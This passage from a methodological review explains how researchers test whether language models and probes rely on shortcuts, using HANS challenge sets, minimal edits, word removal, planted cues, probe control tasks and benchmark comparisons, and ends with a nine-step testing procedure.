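| any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

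They had reason to suspect these shortcuts. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the first shortcut and only 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. They wrote 30 sentence templates, half following the shortcuts and half breaking them, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template.

All four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on HANS when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, far worse than guessing. Unfamiliar or difficult sentences alone would not normally produce such a large gap. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their accuracy was similar on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

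A challenge set can also distinguish models that score similarly in-domain. In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, the larger RoBERTa model was 2 points ahead of the smaller BERT model on SNLI (92.6 and 90.6) but nearly 16 points ahead on the HANS challenge set (73.7 and 58.1).

A test is weaker if the model has trained on similar examples. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, most of the models did very well on HANS. To find out whether the models had only memorised the templates, the researchers withheld some templates from training. BERT handled some of the withheld types well, but scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow. It had seen many passives in training where the hypothesis did not follow, and had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to reject all passives.

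HANS also tests only for shortcuts that its designers thought of. A model that passes could still be relying on something else.

### Removing words and making minimal edits

Another test removes the words that should decide the label. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Removing "the", "was" and "by" leaves "judge paid actor" and "actor paid judge". A careful reader would now get both labels wrong, while a model that only checks for shared words would still call both pairs entailment.

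If a model's accuracy hardly changes after the removal, it probably didn't need the grammar. This only holds if its accuracy on the full sentences is well above chance, as with Feger and colleagues' word removal. Having people label the shortened texts shows whether the remaining words are still enough to identify the label. Removing the same number of other words shows how much of any drop in accuracy comes from damaging the text.

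*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) notes that earlier studies found fine-tuned models often gave the same label even after the words in their input were shuffled. Nearly all of those studies predate models trained to follow instructions, so their results may not apply to current systems.

A minimal edit keeps the text readable and changes only what is necessary to change the label. Gururangan and colleagues use the example of an SNLI premise that describes a woman talking to two men on a loading dock. The premise entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock." Replacing "at least" with "fewer than" turns the entailment into a contradiction but keeps the topic and most of the words. A model that ignores the edit will give both versions the same label and get at most one right, so researchers can require both answers to be correct before counting the pair as correct.

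Dutt and colleagues tested their SNLI models on a set of such edits made by annotators. They also tested them on SNLI pairs that a program had translated into Portuguese and back, which should change the wording but not the label:

| Model | Original SNLI | Translated and back | Edited to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 90.6 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 92.6 | 85.7 | 81.3 |

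RoBERTa lost 11.3 points on the edited pairs and 6.9 on the translated ones. More than half of its loss on the edits could therefore come from unfamiliar wording, although translation may also have changed the meaning of some pairs. BERT lost 14.5 and 6.3 points, so it seems to have depended more than RoBERTa on cues that the edits left in place.

Researchers can also do the reverse and change a suspected cue while leaving the property alone. This shows whether a model uses a cue that a partial-input baseline has found. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for language models that try to locate the error in a record of an AI agent's actions. It moves one cue but not the error, so a change in the model's answer must come from the cue. Shen and colleagues tested coherence in a similar way, editing pronouns to add one known clash to the text and leaving the rest alone.

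### Breaking one cue by design

Researchers have the most control when they plant the cue themselves. In the experiment described earlier, Shaib and colleagues gave each subject area its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", while facts about genres had a pattern that was worded differently but meant much the same. After fine-tuning, they put facts about countries into the genre pattern and asked for the missing name.

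They also varied the patterns. These are the shares of correct answers for the smallest and largest of their instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models:

| Version of the pattern | 1B, own pattern | 1B, another area's | 13B, own pattern | 13B, another area's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
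| Random words of the same grammatical types | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The drop in the first row comes from the change of pattern, not from harder facts, a different definition or missing knowledge. The larger model did much better on paraphrases of the familiar pattern.

Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models tied subject areas to syntax, the grammatical structure of sentences. The results with antonyms fit this conclusion, since reversing the meaning barely mattered. The results with random words fit less well, because scores in the familiar area fell to 0.24 or below even though the sequence of nouns, verbs and other word types stayed the same. The models seem to have needed familiar phrasing as well as familiar grammar.

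The researchers looked for the same effect in models that other people had trained. They classed a prompt as in-domain if the model had answered it correctly with the exact wording. With synonyms, OLMo-2-7B, which had seen the relevant sentiment data in training, scored 0.85 on in-domain prompts and 0.48 on the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was trained on the same data. But a model would tend to do worse with synonyms on the other prompts anyway, because it had already failed on them. The experiment with planted patterns doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the patterns before training.

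### Control tasks for probes

A probe that predicts a property from a model's activations may have learned the task itself, even if the model barely represents the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes trained to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

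| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes performed about equally well on the real task. But the neural network did almost as well at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

A control has to account for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper's control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284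 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

Low selectivity doesn't always mean a bad probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the study, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. High selectivity can also mislead, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it as a sign that the model represents the property. If every lie in a dataset follows a certain kind of prompt, as in *Rift*, a probe could detect the prompt and still be highly selective, because the kind of prompt doesn't predict the random labels.

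A second control that can help is to compare a probe with the best classifier that uses only surface features of the text, as Braun (2026) does in *Excess Separability*. Braun wanted to detect contamination, where a probe can succeed simply because the two sets of texts differ in topic or style. Subtracting the effect of such differences adds uncertainty. In one test, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for this uncertainty, and the result was no longer significant by the usual standard.

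### Benchmarks for shortcuts disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that existing benchmarks for reliance on shortcuts often disagree, so testing on one is not enough. It compared 22 training methods, most designed to reduce this reliance, on eight benchmarks. It scored each method by its accuracy on the worst group, usually the examples where the shortcut misleads. The best method on Waterbirds, where a bird's background is a misleading cue, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

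Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that don't.

To apply the third requirement, they measured how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the shortcut. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on the rarer groups, which discourages use of the shortcut, then compared how well each predicted the labels in the worst group. If the second model does much better, the shortcut causes much of the difficulty.

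MultiNLI met the first two requirements but not the third, and the second model did slightly worse on it than the first. The worst group in MultiNLI may therefore be hard for some reason other than the shortcut. CivilComments, the other text benchmark, did better on all of these measures except the spread of scores between methods. Only two of the eight benchmarks are text, so the study provides stronger evidence about images than about language.

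Later work on language supports the same conclusion. Štefánik and colleagues found that some unseen question-answering datasets were much worse than others at identifying models that relied on shortcuts, and Boglioni and colleagues found no stable agreement between inference datasets. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the benchmark whose shortcut causes about as much difficulty as the one in the problem at hand. This requires knowing what the shortcut is, so researchers have to search for cues before they choose a test.

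### A procedure

The tests below start with checks of the data, because the results determine which later tests researchers need. Passing a test rules out the explanation in the last column only for the cues and datasets tested.

| Step | What researchers do | What counts as a pass | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the labelling rules, and relabel a sample of source and target texts under the source's rules | The new labels mostly match the old ones | The datasets label different properties |
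| 2 | Train partial-input baselines and simple rules based on length, topic or single words | They do no better than the majority-class baseline | One of these simple cues is enough to predict the label |
| 3 | Fine-tune the model several times, or try several prompts | The results are similar each time | One lucky or unlucky run |
| 4 | Test on several datasets collected in different ways, and report target drops | The target drops are small | The model relies on cues found only in the source |
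| 5 | Build a challenge set for each cue found in step 2, and for suspected cues that step 2 can't detect | Accuracy stays high where the cue misleads | The model relies on that cue, even if every dataset shares it |
| 6 | Make minimal edits that change the property, and others that change only a cue | The answer changes in the first case and not in the second | The model ignores the part of the text that decides the label |
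| 7 | Remove the words that should decide the label | Accuracy falls, and by more than after removing other words | The remaining words are enough for the model's score |
| 8 | Test on new texts with private labels | The score matches that on older texts of similar difficulty | The model memorised the answers |
| 9 | For a probe, add a control task and a classifier that uses only surface features | The probe clearly beats both | The probe memorised the labels or needed only surface features |

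A failure at step 2 provides the cues for step 5. In the earlier student essay example, a rule based only on sentence length would score 95% and reveal the artefact before anyone trained a language model. Step 4 might not expose a model that follows this rule, because length could be nearly as reliable a cue in the other datasets.

Step 5 would expose it, because on a set of short arguments and long non-arguments, the length-only model would score 0%, while the property-only model would still score 85% if its errors don't depend on length. To check whether length is the cause, researchers could then lengthen short arguments that the model gets wrong, without changing the reasons they give. If the model now classifies them as arguments, it is responding to length.
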